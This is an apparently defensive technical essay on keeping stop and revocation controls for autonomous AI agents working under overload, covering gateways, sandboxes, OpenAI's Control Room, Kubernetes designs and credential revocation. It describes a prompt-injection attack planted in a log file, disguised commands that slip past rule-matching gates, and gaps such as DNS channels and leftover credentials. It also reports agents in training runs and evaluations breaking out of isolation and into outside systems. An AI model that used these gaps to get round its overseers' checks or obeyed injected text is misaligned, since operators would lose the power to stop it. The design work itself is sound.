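# Separating control plane from data plane in autonomous software agents, and keeping stop and revoke working under overload

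## Control plane and data plane in an agent system

An autonomous software agent is a program that works towards a goal by repeatedly calling a language model and carrying out the actions specified in the model's output. It might read a customer's email, look up the order and issue a refund without anyone approving the individual steps. Its operator needs ways to limit what it can do, revoke permissions and stop it. The components that determine what the agent may do (identity, grants, budgets, revocation and stop) form its *control plane*. The components that do the agent's work (observation, model calls and tool actions) form its *data plane*.

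Operators have two reasons to keep the planes apart. An agent that can edit its own permissions has no real limits, and a stop command that waits behind the agents' own traffic may arrive too late to matter.

### Model, harness and loop

A language model by itself only turns text into text, so it cannot open a file or move money. A second program, the harness, connects it to tools. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how this works in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness assembles a prompt from instructions, a list of available tools and the user's request, and sends it to the model. The model replies with either a final message or a request for a tool call, such as running a command that lists the files in a folder. If the reply is a tool call, the harness makes the call, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. The cycle repeats until the model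 sends a final message, and Bolin notes that an agent could make hundreds of tool calls before then.

In the simplest design, the model's output determines when the agent stops. *SoK* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026), a survey of attacks on agents, lists more stopping criteria: the goal is satisfied, the budget runs out, or the model refuses. The budget is the easiest to impose from outside, provided that something other than the agent tracks usage.

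A working deployment surrounds the loop with a good deal of other software, which sorts roughly as follows.

| Component | What it does | Plane |
|---|---|---|
| Model endpoint | Generates text and tool requests | Data |
| Harness | Builds prompts, runs the loop, makes tool calls | Data |
| System prompt, conversation history, memory | Text that the model reads | Data |
| Tools and tool servers | Carry out actions | Data |
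| Orchestrator | Hands tasks to agents | Data |
| Gateway, sandbox | Allows or refuses each request | Enforcement point, on the border |
| Identity service, credential issuer | Establishes which agent is calling, issues grants | Control |
| Policy store, approval queue | Holds the rules and the human decisions | Control |
| Budget counter | Counts spending and actions | Control |
| Revocation list, stop service | Withdraws grants, halts agents | Control |

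Some of these placements are debatable. A system prompt, the operator's standing instructions to the model, often contains rules such as "never delete a production database". It belongs to the data plane because such a rule takes effect only if the model follows it. Dehghantanha and Homayoun instead count the system prompt and the model's weights in the "trusted computing base", the set of components whose compromise undermines the whole system. But they also tell operators to assume that the model may follow any malicious instruction it receives, which means it may break a rule in the prompt.

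The harness is also hard to assign to one plane, since many harnesses contain permission checks. Codex has a sandbox, a restricted environment for running commands. The harness inserts a message describing the sandbox into the prompt, but the restrictions are enforced by the sandbox, not the message. According to Bolin, the sandbox covers only the shell tool that Codex provides. Tools from outside servers have to supply their own guardrails, so a check built into the harness can cover one tool but not another.

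An *enforcement point* allows or refuses requests according to rules set by the control plane, but its load comes from the data plane. In the Kubernetes design of *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026), for instance, every action passes through a gateway, and agents have no route to the cluster's management interface or to the internet, except for the model endpoint. This makes the gateway hard to avoid, but it also makes it busy.

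### Terms for permissions and stops

A *grant* permits one agent to take named actions on named resources for a limited time. For example, a grant might let the refund agent issue refunds on one shop's orders until six in the evening. Withdrawing it early, say at noon, is *revocation*. The *revocation delay* is the time from the order to revoke until no enforcement point accepts the grant, so a single gateway with an old copy of the rules prolongs it. A *lease* is a grant that expires unless the control plane renews it. To withdraw many grants at once, an operator can raise a *revocation epoch*, a shared counter that invalidates every grant issued under an earlier value. *Sovereign Execution Broker* (2026) proposes a broker that creates each credential only at the moment of execution and ties it to such an epoch, so agents hold no standing credentials for changing infrastructure.

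A *budget* limits the money, tokens (the units of text that a model processes), actions or time an agent can use, and a component outside the agent tracks usage. A *stop command* is an instruction to an agent, or a group of agents, to make no further progress. *Stop latency* is the time from issuing the command until the stopped agents' last action ends. This action can end well after the last model call. For example, a database migration that began a second before the command still has to finish or roll back.

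*Reserved capacity* is processing, memory, connections or bandwidth that ordinary agent work can never use. An *out-of-band channel* is a path for control messages that does not share resources with the agent's own traffic. An enforcement point that cannot reach the control plane must either refuse requests (*fail closed*) or allow them (*fail open*). *Break-glass access* gives human operators separate credentials for use when normal access fails.

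### From telephone exchanges to clusters

Telephone exchanges used to signal to one another over the same circuit that carried the conversation. *LLMs' Data-Control Path Insecurity* (Schneier, 2024) describes how, in the 1960s, a caller could make free calls from an AT&T pay phone by playing a 2,600 Hz tone into it, and a plastic whistle from a cereal box produced the right tone. AT&T could change the tones or try to keep them secret, but it could not remove the weakness while voice and commands shared a channel.

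In May 1976, the Bell System linked offices in Madison, Wisconsin, and Chicago using a new arrangement that sent signals over a separate data link between exchanges. Preventing fraud was a fairly small part of the case for it. In *Common Channel Interoffice Signaling*, Ritchie and Menard (1978) listed the slowness of the existing system first. A call over several links could take 10 to 20 seconds to connect, and signalling accounted for most of that time. They then listed the small number of available signals, interference and fraud as a single item, and the cost of equipment at both ends of every voice channel. They also expected the new network to carry overload controls quickly to congested exchanges. In a companion article, Dahlbom and Ryan (1978) claim that the customer's channel and the signalling channel are completely independent.

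Routers went through a similar change a generation later. *The Road to SDN*, a history of programmable networks by Feamster, Rexford and Zegura, defines the control plane as the part that decides how to handle traffic and the data plane as the part that forwards traffic according to those decisions. Conventional routers coupled the two tightly, which made it very hard to debug a configuration or predict where traffic would go. From about 2001 to 2007, researchers and network operators developed open interfaces between the two planes.

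Cloud companies then adopted these terms. In *Control planes and data planes*, AWS classifies launching a virtual machine as a control-plane action and the running machine as part of the data plane. Kubernetes, a system for running software containers across many machines, has the same division. Its control plane consists of an API server, a store for the cluster's state, a scheduler and a set of controllers. On each worker machine, a process called the kubelet keeps the containers running. A single service can also have both planes. In *Appendix A*, AWS assigns creating roles and attaching policies to the control plane of its identity service, which also has a data plane.

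According to AWS, control planes tend to be complicated systems of workflows, business logic and databases, so they are statistically more likely to fail than the simpler data plane. If the same holds for agent systems, the stop command is in the control plane, the part that fails more often.

An agent may also be able to operate the control plane, which telephone calls and packets seldom could (callers who whistled control tones were the exception). With a shell tool and a stray administrator credential, an agent can call the control plane's interface much as an engineer would.

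### Wider meanings, and the separate problem of prompts

"Agent control plane" has also become a broad product category. IBM's *What is an agent control plane?* defines it as the system that deploys, operates, monitors and governs agents across an organisation. Its definition includes request routing, shared memory, telemetry and version management. *A Deterministic Control Plane for LLM Coding Agents* (2026) extends the term to writing and distributing agent definitions. Lin, Pao and colleagues (2026), in *Model-Native Computing Architecture*, divide the planes differently, with probabilistic model inference on one side and deterministic scheduling and control on the other. Much of a harness would fall on the control side of that division, although it runs the agent's work.

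The narrow meaning is more useful for questions about stopping, because a product can satisfy IBM's definition and still process stop commands on the same servers that route every request and collect every log line. Forrester's *Announcing Our Evaluation Of The Agent Control Plane Market* also lists a wide range of features, but argues that oversight must sit outside the agent's execution loop so that people can still intervene when an agent or its runtime behaves unpredictably. Its supporting examples, an experimentation platform at Airbnb and model-risk review at JPMorgan, concern independent governance and do not test whether a command gets through under load.

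Separating instructions from data inside a prompt is a different, unsolved problem. In prompt injection, text that the model reads, such as a web page or an email, takes over the agent's behaviour. Schneier compares this to the pay-phone whistle, but concludes that the telephone company's remedy is not available, since a language model is useful only because its input changes what it does. David C reaches much the same conclusion in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, because a model only predicts the next token and has no internal boundary that marks some tokens as commands. He doubts that a complete fix will ever exist, and advises putting deterministic safeguards outside the model to constrain what the system can do.

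A two-plane design follows that advice and does not depend on solving the prompt problem. A gateway can refuse a refund above the limit regardless of what text led the model to request it. But if an email with injected instructions leads the model to request a refund within the limit, on an order that the grant covers, the gateway will allow it.

### Separation of authority and separation of failure

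Separating the planes involves two properties, and a system can have either without the other. *Separation of authority* means the agent cannot alter its controls. *Separation of failure* means the agent's load or failure cannot disable those controls.

In OpenAI's outage of 11 December 2024, overload made controls unusable without anyone tampering with them. OpenAI reports in *API, ChatGPT & Sora Facing Issues* that a new telemetry service made thousands of machines run resource-intensive Kubernetes operations at once, which overwhelmed the API servers. Engineers identified the cause within minutes but could not remove the service, because removing it required access to those same servers. No AI agent was involved, but any stop command that depends on an interface the agents can flood could fail the same way.

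The whistle is an imperfect example of the opposite case. Callers used it to take command of the switch without overloading anything, but the old telephone network also lacked separation of failure. Ritchie and Menard report that transmission faults could produce many false signals at once and seriously disrupt the exchanges.

Approvals give a clearer example, though a hypothetical one. Accountants have long divided sensitive tasks so that nobody approves their own request, and *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026) relays a warning that agents can get around this rule by routing requests through each other. Even if an approval service ran on its own servers and network, where no volume of agent traffic could take it down, two agents with approval rights could still authorise anything for each other. Extra servers would not prevent this, just as a stricter rule about who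 may edit permissions would not have helped OpenAI's engineers.

### Assumed faults, with a worked example

In this illustrative example, which isn't based on a measured deployment, 2,000 agents each make one checked action a second. A gateway compares each checked action with the agent's grants before allowing it. Twenty identical gateway replicas share the traffic. Each can handle 125 requests a second and normally receives 100, which is 80% of its capacity. Together they can handle 2,500 requests a second, leaving 500 to spare.

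A runaway loop is an agent that keeps acting without getting closer to its goal. It can arise by accident, but Dehghantanha and Homayoun also list it as an attack, in which someone induces an agent to loop to exhaust quotas or run up the bill. If 56 agents, under 3% of the fleet, start looping and each makes ten requests a second instead of one, total demand reaches 2,504 requests a second and uses up the spare capacity.

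In a retry storm, the software repeats requests that have timed out, and the repeats add to the load that caused the timeouts. If the software sends every request in the example three times, the gateways receive 6,000 a second, more than twice what they can process, even though the agents are attempting no more work.

Agents may also be hijacked or disobedient. Prompt injection can make an agent serve an attacker's ends, and a defence should assume this will happen. The Berkman Klein Center's *promptware kill chain* (2026) summarises a proposal by Schneier and coauthors to assume the initial intrusion succeeds and limit what follows, partly by restricting the agent's permitted actions. A disobedient agent carries on after an instruction to stop, with no attacker involved. Both cases pose much the same problem for the design of the controls, because the agent may use any permission it holds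 and a stop message may have no effect.

Components also crash, including those in the control plane. With four of the twenty replicas down, the remaining sixteen can process exactly the 2,000 requests that arrive each second. With five down, capacity falls to 1,875 and the backlog grows by 125 requests every second. Some of those requests will then time out, and retries will begin. If an operator then tries to stop the fleet and the command has to pass through the same gateways, it joins the growing queue.

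## Where controls are enforced

An agent's request passes through several pieces of software before it has any effect, and an operator can put a check at each of them. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* describes an attack that passes through them all. An attacker adds a line to a log file, telling any agent that reads it to free up capacity by scaling the checkout service to zero, which shuts down every running copy. If the model follows the instruction, the harness turns its output into a tool call. The call passes through a gateway to a tool server, which sends it to the Kubernetes API server, and the checkout service goes down. A check at any of these points might block the request, but a hijacked agent can bypass some checks much more easily than others.

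### The reference monitor

The usual test for such a check comes from *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972), written for the US Air Force. It describes the *reference monitor*, a mechanism that checks every attempt by a program to use a file or other resource against a record of what that program may do. A reference monitor must meet three conditions: every request goes through it, the programs it controls cannot tamper with it, and it is small enough for people to analyse and test until they are confident that it works.

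Every request must go through the check, because an attacker can send harmful requests by any route that skips it. The checker and its rules must be protected from tampering, because an attacker who can edit either could make it approve anything. The checker must also be small, because one that runs to a million lines probably contains mistakes that its owners have not found.

A design can meet all three conditions and still enforce bad rules. Even a perfect checker would pass the injected refund that stays within the limit. The conditions also don't cover load. They test whether authority is separated, and a design can pass even if its control and data planes fail together. A gateway with a ten-minute queue could satisfy all three, since it would still check each request eventually.

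### Six places for a check

| Place | What it can stop | What it misses | What it costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Mistakes by a model that follows the rule | Anything a hijacked or disobedient model does | Some tokens on every model call; needless questions to the user |
| Harness | Tool calls that the harness makes itself | Tools that run elsewhere; an agent that can edit the harness | Little delay, but every team has to maintain its own check |
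| Tool gateway | Any call through it, judged by agent, tool and arguments | Calls by another route; harmful calls that the rules allow | Delay on each call; a busy component that every agent shares |
| Target system's access control | Forbidden requests by any route, even with a stolen credential | Harmful requests within the permission; actions on other systems | Separate rules for every system, often coarse ones |
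| Network exit | Connections to destinations off the list | Data sent to listed destinations; damage inside the network | Tools that need the web stop working; someone has to maintain the list |
| Inference engine | All further model output for a job | Actions under way; code that needs no model; models elsewhere | A check on each model request, or a delay from caching |

*Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* tested prompt rules on Claude Opus 5, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GPT-6 Astra. Each model was instructed to require explicit approval before any dangerous action, and then ruled on 150 proposed actions, five times each. Together, the models let through 78.1% of the dangerous actions. That figure includes requests for confirmation, on the assumption that an agent working alone would answer its own question, so it would be lower with a person there to reply. Even with the randomness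 setting at zero, a model's five rulings on the same case agreed only 48.7% to 71.3% of the time. Nobody can verify a checker this inconsistent, and prompt injection can tamper with it.

A check in the harness is ordinary code, so it doesn't have this problem. But the harness often runs on the same machine as the agent's shell commands, and an agent that can write to the harness's files can edit the check. An organisation with forty teams may also have forty harnesses, some with no check at all.

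A gateway avoids both difficulties by running where the agent has no write access, and one gateway can serve every team. It also has to check the arguments of each call, not just the tool's name. In the checkout attack, scaling a service is a routine operation, and the call is harmful only because its argument is zero.

Even a gate that inspects arguments can fail if it judges a request by its wording. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* tested its own gate against 117 disguised commands. With no gate, 98.3% succeeded. A gate that matched the text of commands against rules cut this to 43.6%, and a fuller version of the design cut it to 30.8%. Adding the operating system's sandbox cut it to 7.7%. Text matching can miss a write because the same file path can be written in several ways, and a program can use a Python function instead of a shell command. The sandbox acts when the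 program tries to write to the file, so the wording of the command doesn't matter.

The 7.7% comes from a model of the sandbox's behaviour. In a rerun of the relevant commands against the real sandbox, 5 of 66 (7.6%) took effect, though the two methods often gave different results for individual commands. In a separate comparison of 88 commands with the sandbox on and off, the sandbox refused 45 that went through when it was off, and no command went through only when it was on. This is fairly strong evidence for putting a check close to the resource, but the exact percentages may not carry over to other systems because they come from one Windows machine and one author's benchmark.

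The gate in this study has only 1,635 lines of Python and 17 rules, which makes testing feasible. Testing was still necessary, because the benchmark found four defects that design review had missed. In one, the gate checked a fingerprint of the agent's stated action but not the file that would run, so an agent could obtain approval, swap the file and execute something else.

Using two enforcement points creates its own problems. The combined system refused 6 of 54 legitimate tasks (11.1%), none of them because of the gate's rules. The gate allowed work in a temporary folder but the sandbox did not, so a task could pass the first check and fail the second. The gate also searched a log of earlier decisions, and finding the oldest of 50,000 records took 676 milliseconds, or 228 after a fix. According to the study, an attacker could exploit this slow search to delay the gate.

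Access control in the target system applies whichever route a request takes, but it is often too coarse. For example, Kubernetes role permissions can't let an agent scale services while forbidding it to scale them to zero. That requires a separate rule that checks the content of the request.

Controls at the network exit have to list permitted destinations by domain name, because outside services change their IP addresses. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* reports that support for this varies. Amazon's built-in network policy for Kubernetes cannot filter by name, Google's version covers at most 50 addresses per name, and Microsoft warns of possible slowdowns above roughly 1,000 requests a second per pod (the unit in which Kubernetes runs containers). If an outside company hosts the model, the list must also include the model's endpoint, so an agent can send confidential data there in a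 prompt over a permitted connection.

The inference engine is the software that runs a model on graphics processors to generate its output. Only the company that operates the engine can put a check inside it. A business that rents a model can get part of the effect by sending its model calls through its own gateway.

### OpenAI's Control Room

On 9 November 2026, OpenAI announced a system that enforces stops in the inference engine. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central service that connects every inference workload in the company's research infrastructure, including the agents that run during training and evaluation. A workload, or job, might be a reinforcement learning experiment, an evaluation or a large data-processing run. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Develops AI Kill Switch For Rogue Models* (2026) sets out the sequence:

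1. A researcher starts a job. The job's code registers with Control Room, links the job to an approved safety case and requests a job ID.
2. Control Room records the job and returns the ID.
3. Whenever the job needs model output, its code sends a request to an inference engine, along with the ID.
4. The engine checks with Control Room that the job still has authorisation, and then generates the output.
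5. To stop the job, a person or a monitoring system sends an order to Control Room, which marks that ID as stopped.
6. The job's code can keep sending requests, but at the next check Control Room denies authorisation and the engine refuses.

A safety case is a documented argument, with evidence, that an activity is safe enough to go ahead. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) reports that OpenAI requires an approved safety case for every research workload that involves agentic inference. Because of this rule, the register of running jobs also records the safety argument each job depends on.

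The stop applies to a job, not a machine. A job can use several models on different engines, and one engine can serve several jobs, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI ya puede cortar en 35 segundos cualquier experimento con sus modelos*. Switching off an engine would therefore interrupt unrelated work and might leave the suspect job running elsewhere. Marking the job's ID cuts it off from every engine without affecting other jobs. This depends on each job using its own ID, because a stopped job that could use another job's ID, or register again under a new one, would keep running.

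According to Diario TI, OpenAI chose not to put the check in the workload code because researchers and teams write and run that code themselves, it changes often, and control over it is highly decentralised. A team could leave the check out or break it by accident. All of OpenAI's research uses only a few inference code paths, which the company deploys more centrally and uniformly. This fits Anderson's conditions well, because a few shared paths are easier to cover completely and to examine than hundreds of experiments.

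Coverage is still not automatic, because someone with access to the machines could start an engine without the check or with it switched off. OpenAI continuously sweeps for such engines, using both agents and ordinary programs. A sweep finds a bypass only after it exists, so it is weaker than making one impossible. TechRadar's *'The models are really devious'* reports that Richard Ho, OpenAI's head of hardware, argued in a 2025 conference talk that safety software is designed on the assumption that the hardware is secure. He wanted kill switches built into the hardware.

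#### The 35-second maximum

The Indian Express' *OpenAI’s new kill switch can stop ‘rogue’ AI models in 35 seconds* quotes OpenAI's definition of the stop time, which runs from when Control Room receives the instruction until "further progress is no longer possible". OpenAI attributes the delay to a caching layer, which it needs to handle the volume of requests. The cache lets an engine reuse a recent answer instead of contacting Control Room for every piece of output.

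Reusing stored authorisations delays revocation. Suppose a job sends 20 requests a second to each of nine engines, and each engine reuses an authorisation for 30 seconds, so one check covers 600 requests. If a stop order arrives just after an engine has stored an approval, that engine keeps serving the job for almost 30 seconds. If the stored approvals expire at random, independent moments within the 30 seconds after the order, each engine continues for 15 seconds on average, and about 2,700 requests get through. Revocation is complete only when the last approval expires. With n engines and a storage time of T, this takes T × n/(n + 1) on average, which is 27 seconds here. Adding engines therefore brings the average delay closer to the maximum, T.

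Storing answers for only three seconds would cut the delay tenfold but require ten times as many checks. OpenAI says it is working to bring the delay to zero. That would require either a fresh check on every request or a way for Control Room to cancel stored answers immediately.

The cache probably also helps under overload. In the invented example, the number of checks depends on the number of jobs and engines, not on how many requests each job makes. A runaway job that sends ten times as many requests to the same engines would cause no extra checks, so it couldn't overload the service that has to stop it.

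The 35-second maximum doesn't include the time taken to decide on a stop, or some of what can happen after the order. A monitoring system can order a stop by itself if the problem is serious enough, but people may take much longer to decide. Under a procedure that OpenAI described in August 2026, a highest-priority alert pages three teams, who are expected to pause the activity if they cannot conclusively rule out a real problem within 30 minutes. That is about fifty times the 35-second maximum.

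The workload code keeps running after the stop order, and a script the agent has already started can continue without further model output. Stop latency can therefore exceed 35 seconds.

If Control Room fails or an attacker disables it, the engines refuse all inference requests until it returns. Diario TI reports that at the time of the announcement this already applied to all research jobs with frontier models, the company's most capable ones, and that OpenAI planned to extend it to its other research within days. An attacker therefore gains nothing by disabling the service first, but any outage halts the research that depends on it.

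All of these figures come from OpenAI. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* notes that the company has not disclosed independent results for performance under different operating conditions, how often it has used the system to terminate jobs, or how many false alerts have led to interventions. The design is plausible and the reason for the delay makes sense, but outsiders have no evidence that the maximum holds when the service is under heavy load.

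### The Kubernetes reference architecture

*Containing the Autonomous Operator*, from October 2026, places its checks after the model's output and controls what the agent can do with it. It treats the model provider as an outside party and assumes that once an injection succeeds, the attacker chooses every tool and every argument.

The agent's pod can reach only the gateway, a single model endpoint and the cluster's DNS service. It has no route to the API server. Tool servers behind the gateway hold the credentials for changing the cluster, so the agent cannot make a change alone.

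When the agent requests an action, the gateway identifies the agent and the user it is acting for, then sends the tool name and arguments to a policy engine. The sample policy lets an agent read within its own namespaces, which are named partitions of the cluster, and propose configuration changes to approved code repositories, where a person reviews them. A disruptive action in production requires human approval, which covers only that exact call and expires. The policy denies requests to scale to zero outright.

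The API server runs a second check. Its admission policy, a rule applied to the content of each change, repeats the ban on scaling to zero and also forbids agents to delete workloads. This overlap with the gateway is deliberate. The gateway can block requests earlier and with more context, but the server also checks requests that bypass the gateway, such as those an agent sends directly with a stolen token.

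The sample admission policy applies only to accounts in the agents' namespace, but in normal operation changes arrive under the tool servers' accounts, which are in a different namespace. As printed, the policy would catch an agent with a stolen agent token but miss a bad request that a misconfigured gateway had passed to a tool server. The paper's list of components specifies rules that match both kinds of account, so an operator who copied only the sample would have less protection than the design is meant to provide.

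On paper, the design does well on Anderson's first condition, because the network blocks every route that the operator has not listed. To guard against tampering, the platform team owns the link between an agent's account and its cloud permissions, so an agent that can edit its own namespace cannot widen those permissions. The weak point is the amount of software that must be trusted, which includes the Kubernetes control plane, the operating system kernel on each machine, the container runtime, the policy engines, the gateway and the identity provider. Few operators could examine all of that. The paper lists the remaining risks as flaws in the policy engines and the isolation software, and policies that drift apart over time. It reports no measurements of attack success, delay or cost.

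A stop in Control Room cuts off the model but leaves the job's code running. The Kubernetes gateway instead cuts off the agent's tools. In the sample configuration, the agent's model calls bypass the gateway, so an agent shut out only there could keep calling the model and running up charges, though it could no longer change the cluster. The paper's kill switch addresses this by also withdrawing the agent's cloud identity, scaling its pod to zero and applying a quarantine network policy.

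### Why one open path defeats the design

The Kubernetes paper argues that withdrawing an agent's identity, both in the cluster and at the gateway, stops the agent even if its pod survives, because every path it can use goes through a check. The argument fails if any path is unchecked. For example, an agent with a leftover administrator password can keep working after it loses its gateway session.

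Partial coverage is less effective than it sounds, because an agent that is trying to get something done will try another route when one fails. Suppose a gateway covers 99 of the 100 routes to a database. It would stop 99% of harmful requests if agents picked routes at random, but an agent that finds the open route can send everything through it.

The sandbox in *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* restricted deletions only on the disk volume that held the agent's workspace. A command to delete a decoy file on another volume ran and reported success. That was only one command out of 66, but an agent that had learned of the gap could have used it repeatedly.

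The Kubernetes design has a possible gap because its sample network policy lets agents look up any name through DNS. An agent can send data out inside the name it looks up and receive data in the reply. Unless the cluster's DNS service filters names, this gives the agent a slow channel to the internet that bypasses both the gateway and the list of permitted destinations. In September 2026, an agent in an OpenAI training run exploited weak DNS filtering to reach an outside chatbot. Such a chatbot is also a model that Control Room doesn't cover.

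Shared infrastructure can create paths that no system diagram shows. CIOL reports that in July 2026, agents in OpenAI's cybersecurity evaluations exploited weaknesses in shared research infrastructure to get past their isolation from the internet, then broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

A second check at the target limits the damage when the first check misses a route, but it protects only that target. The API server's admission policy would still block scaling the checkout to zero, but it wouldn't affect a payment provider that the agent could reach with a stray key. Network rules don't fully solve this either, because a permitted destination may accept any valid credential, including someone else's.

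## Identity, grants and revocation

To withdraw one agent's permissions, an operator must be able to tell that agent's requests from everyone else's. If the refund agent logs in to the payment system with an employee's password, its requests look exactly like the employee's, so the operator can't block the agent without also blocking the employee.

### One identity for each running agent

People often lend agents their own credentials because it is the quickest way to get an agent working. *Back to the Future*, a 2026 post from NIST, the US standards agency, describes this as common with both personal and work accounts. Agents also commonly run on an employee's computer under the employee's account, which lets them act as the employee with broad access.

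When an agent shares a person's credentials, the payment system logs the agent's refunds under that person's name, and investigators can't tell who did what. The agent also gets all of the person's permissions, though it may need only a few. Revoking the credentials locks the person out too, so an operator may hesitate to do it in an emergency.

SC Media's *An identity security crisis looms in the age of agentic AI*, a column by an executive at the identity-security vendor CyberArk, claims that virtually all of the office bots companies adopted some years ago share credentials or impersonate employees. The column gives no data for this, and CyberArk has a commercial interest in the claim. But it is right that an operator can disconnect one misbehaving agent by its identity only if no other agent uses that identity.

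The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its counterparts in the US, Canada, New Zealand and the UK recommend giving each agent a separate cryptographic identity, with its own keys or certificates. Operators should keep a registry of these identities, refuse any agent or key that isn't in it, and periodically compare the registry with the agents that are running. The comparison can reveal agents started outside the normal process.

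Each running copy of an agent should have its own identity. SPIFFE, a framework that issues cryptographic identities to running programs, can do this, but operators often configure it to give every copy of a service the same identity. If forty copies of a refund agent share one identity and an attacker hijacks one of them with a malicious email, revoking that identity also stops the other thirty-nine.

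Many API keys and access tokens are *bearer* credentials, which work for anyone who presents them. NIST warns that people often leave them unprotected in configuration files and logs. Demonstrated Proof-of-Possession ties a token to a private key that the holder must use to sign each request, so a stolen token is useless without the key. This doesn't help against a hijacked agent, because the agent still has its key.

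There is no official guide yet to managing agents' identities, grants and revocation. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) ask whether an agent's identity data should be fixed or last only for one task, and how operators should issue, update and revoke its keys. Galluzzo (2026) reports in *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* that this concept paper, from NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE), drew over 600 formal responses. On its project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, the NCCoE offers a summary of those responses and asks for more. It plans to publish a practice guide eventually.

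### Passing on a grant without enlarging it

Agents often receive permissions from a person and then pass some of them on to other agents. Suppose a manager can refund up to €500 on any order at three shops. She gives the refund agent permission to refund up to €50 at one shop until 6 p.m. The agent then starts a sub-agent to look up a single order, and asks the credential issuer to let the sub-agent read that order for ten minutes.

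The issuer can stop permissions from growing along this chain by granting only the overlap between what the parent has and what it requests for the child:

- permissions of the child = permissions of the parent ∩ permissions requested
- expiry of the child = the earlier of the parent's expiry and the expiry requested

If the agent requests an €80 refund limit for its sub-agent, the sub-agent gets €50, because that is the agent's own limit. If the agent asks for ten minutes at 5:55, the sub-agent gets five, because the agent's own grant expires at 6:00. No agent in the chain, however long, can receive more than the manager had. This holds only if the issuer calculates the overlap from its own record of the parent's grant, because a hijacked agent could lie about what it holds.

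The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its co-authors say that agents should not modify their own privileges, and that delegation needs explicit expiry timers and recorded grant chains. Revocation also requires this record. If a manager leaves the company, the issuer has to find every grant derived from hers, including those held by sub-agents she never knew about.

Taking the overlap at each delegation doesn't prevent the *confused deputy* problem, in which someone with few rights gets a more powerful program to act for them. The same guidance describes an agent that installs software patches and has broad write access to company devices. An insider asks it to apply a patch and also clean up the firewall logs. The agent deletes the logs because its own permissions allow it, even though the insider is outside the privileged IT group and had no right to order the deletion.

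To prevent this, the enforcement point has to check both the requester's permissions and the agent's, and allow only what both permit. The request must identify both at every step. NIST points to *Transaction Tokens*, a specification still in development, as a way to carry this context through a chain of calls and narrow the permissions as agents delegate. It also mentions Rich Authorization Requests, which allow a grant as specific as "refund up to €50 on this order", where older tokens might permit refunds in general.

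Even with narrow grants, an agent may combine two sets of records, each harmless alone, into something its user should not see. Booth and colleagues list this among their open questions, along with how to set minimal permissions for an agent whose necessary actions nobody can fully predict. If the grant is too narrow, the agent keeps asking a person for more access, and NIST warns that people who receive too many such requests start clicking "allow" by reflex.

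### Finding out whether a grant is still valid

The simplest kind of credential is a *self-contained token*, which lists the agent's permissions and an expiry time and carries the issuer's signature. A gateway can verify it with the issuer's public key, without contacting the issuer. This check is fast and puts no load on the control plane, but it cannot detect a revocation. If the token lasts an hour, a revoked agent may keep working for up to an hour.

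In OAuth, a common standard for giving software limited access to a service, the gateway can instead check each token online. It sends the token to the authorisation server, using the method specified in *OAuth 2.0 Token Introspection* (Richer, 2015). The server checks whether the token has expired, whether someone has revoked it, and whether it is valid for the resource in question, then replies that the token is active or inactive. It should not give the reason a token is inactive, to avoid disclosing its internal state.

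Introspection can show that a token has been revoked but can't be used to revoke it. *OAuth 2.0 Token Revocation* (Lodderstedt, Dronia and Scurtescu, 2013) adds a way for the client, the software that obtained the token, to ask the server to revoke it. This suits an agent that has finished its task, but a hijacked agent is unlikely to ask for its own token to be revoked. A draft of the standard edited by Lodderstedt requires the server to invalidate the token immediately, but notes that the change may reach some servers later than others. The draft also covers refresh tokens, which clients exchange for new access tokens. If someone revokes a refresh token, the server should also invalidate the access tokens from the same grant, if it supports this.

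*Global Token Revocation* (Parecki, 2026), still a draft and not an adopted standard, proposes an emergency request that a security tool can send without the client's cooperation. The request revokes all of a user's existing tokens and requires the user to log in again. Shared accounts are a problem here too, because revoking all of an employee's tokens to stop one agent would also log out the employee.

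The control plane can also announce revocations as they happen. Under the OpenID Foundation's Shared Signals framework, it sends a signed event, such as "session revoked", to every service that has subscribed. Notifying twenty gateways of a revocation takes twenty messages, and the gateways don't have to poll. But a gateway that receives no events can't distinguish a quiet period from a failed connection. The framework provides test events for checking the connection, though an operator who needs a firm limit on the delay still has to combine pushed events with an expiry time or regular polling.

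A lease expires even if no message gets through, so it also works as an automatic stop. But every agent has to renew its lease regularly, including the vast majority that nobody wants to revoke.

With a revocation epoch, each gateway stores a copy of the current value and compares every grant with it. If the operator raises the epoch from 41 to 42, for example, a gateway needs to fetch only the new number, however many grants exist.

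The table applies each method to the fleet of 2,000 agents and twenty gateways, with every agent taking one checked action a second. The token, lease and polling times are illustrative.

| Method | When revocation takes effect | Routine load on the control plane | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-contained token, 1 hour | Within an hour | About 0.6 renewals a second | Slow |
| Online check at every use | At the next request | 2,000 lookups a second | Load grows with agent activity |
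| Pushed event | When the event arrives | Almost none; 20 messages per revocation | A lost event goes unnoticed |
| Lease, 30 seconds | Within 30 seconds | About 67 renewals a second | Agents stop if renewal fails |
| Epoch, polled every 5 seconds | Within about 5 seconds | 4 polls a second | One counter revokes everyone |

The guidance from the Australian centre and its partners favours checking identity and authorisation at runtime, for each request, through a central decision point. It gives the example of a customer-support agent that keeps using stored authorisation decisions after an attacker compromises one of its components, letting the attacker reach sensitive account functions. This is good advice for separating authority, but it weakens the separation of failure because the central service must handle a check for every agent request. In the earlier example, the 56 looping agents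 would raise lookups from 2,000 to 2,504 a second, while epoch polls would stay at 4.

A compromise is to use the epoch for ordinary actions and check online only before the most harmful ones. If 1% of the fleet's actions are refunds or deletions, this adds 20 lookups a second. Richer allows this, asking designers to set the storage time according to how sensitive the resource is and how likely someone is to revoke a token during that time.

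### Where the revocation delay comes from

Revocation isn't complete when the operator presses the button. The delay has four parts:

1. The control plane accepts the order. This takes milliseconds on an idle system but may take minutes if the order joins a queue.
2. The change reaches the enforcement points, by a pushed message or at their next poll.
3. Stored approvals expire, as they do in Control Room's engines.
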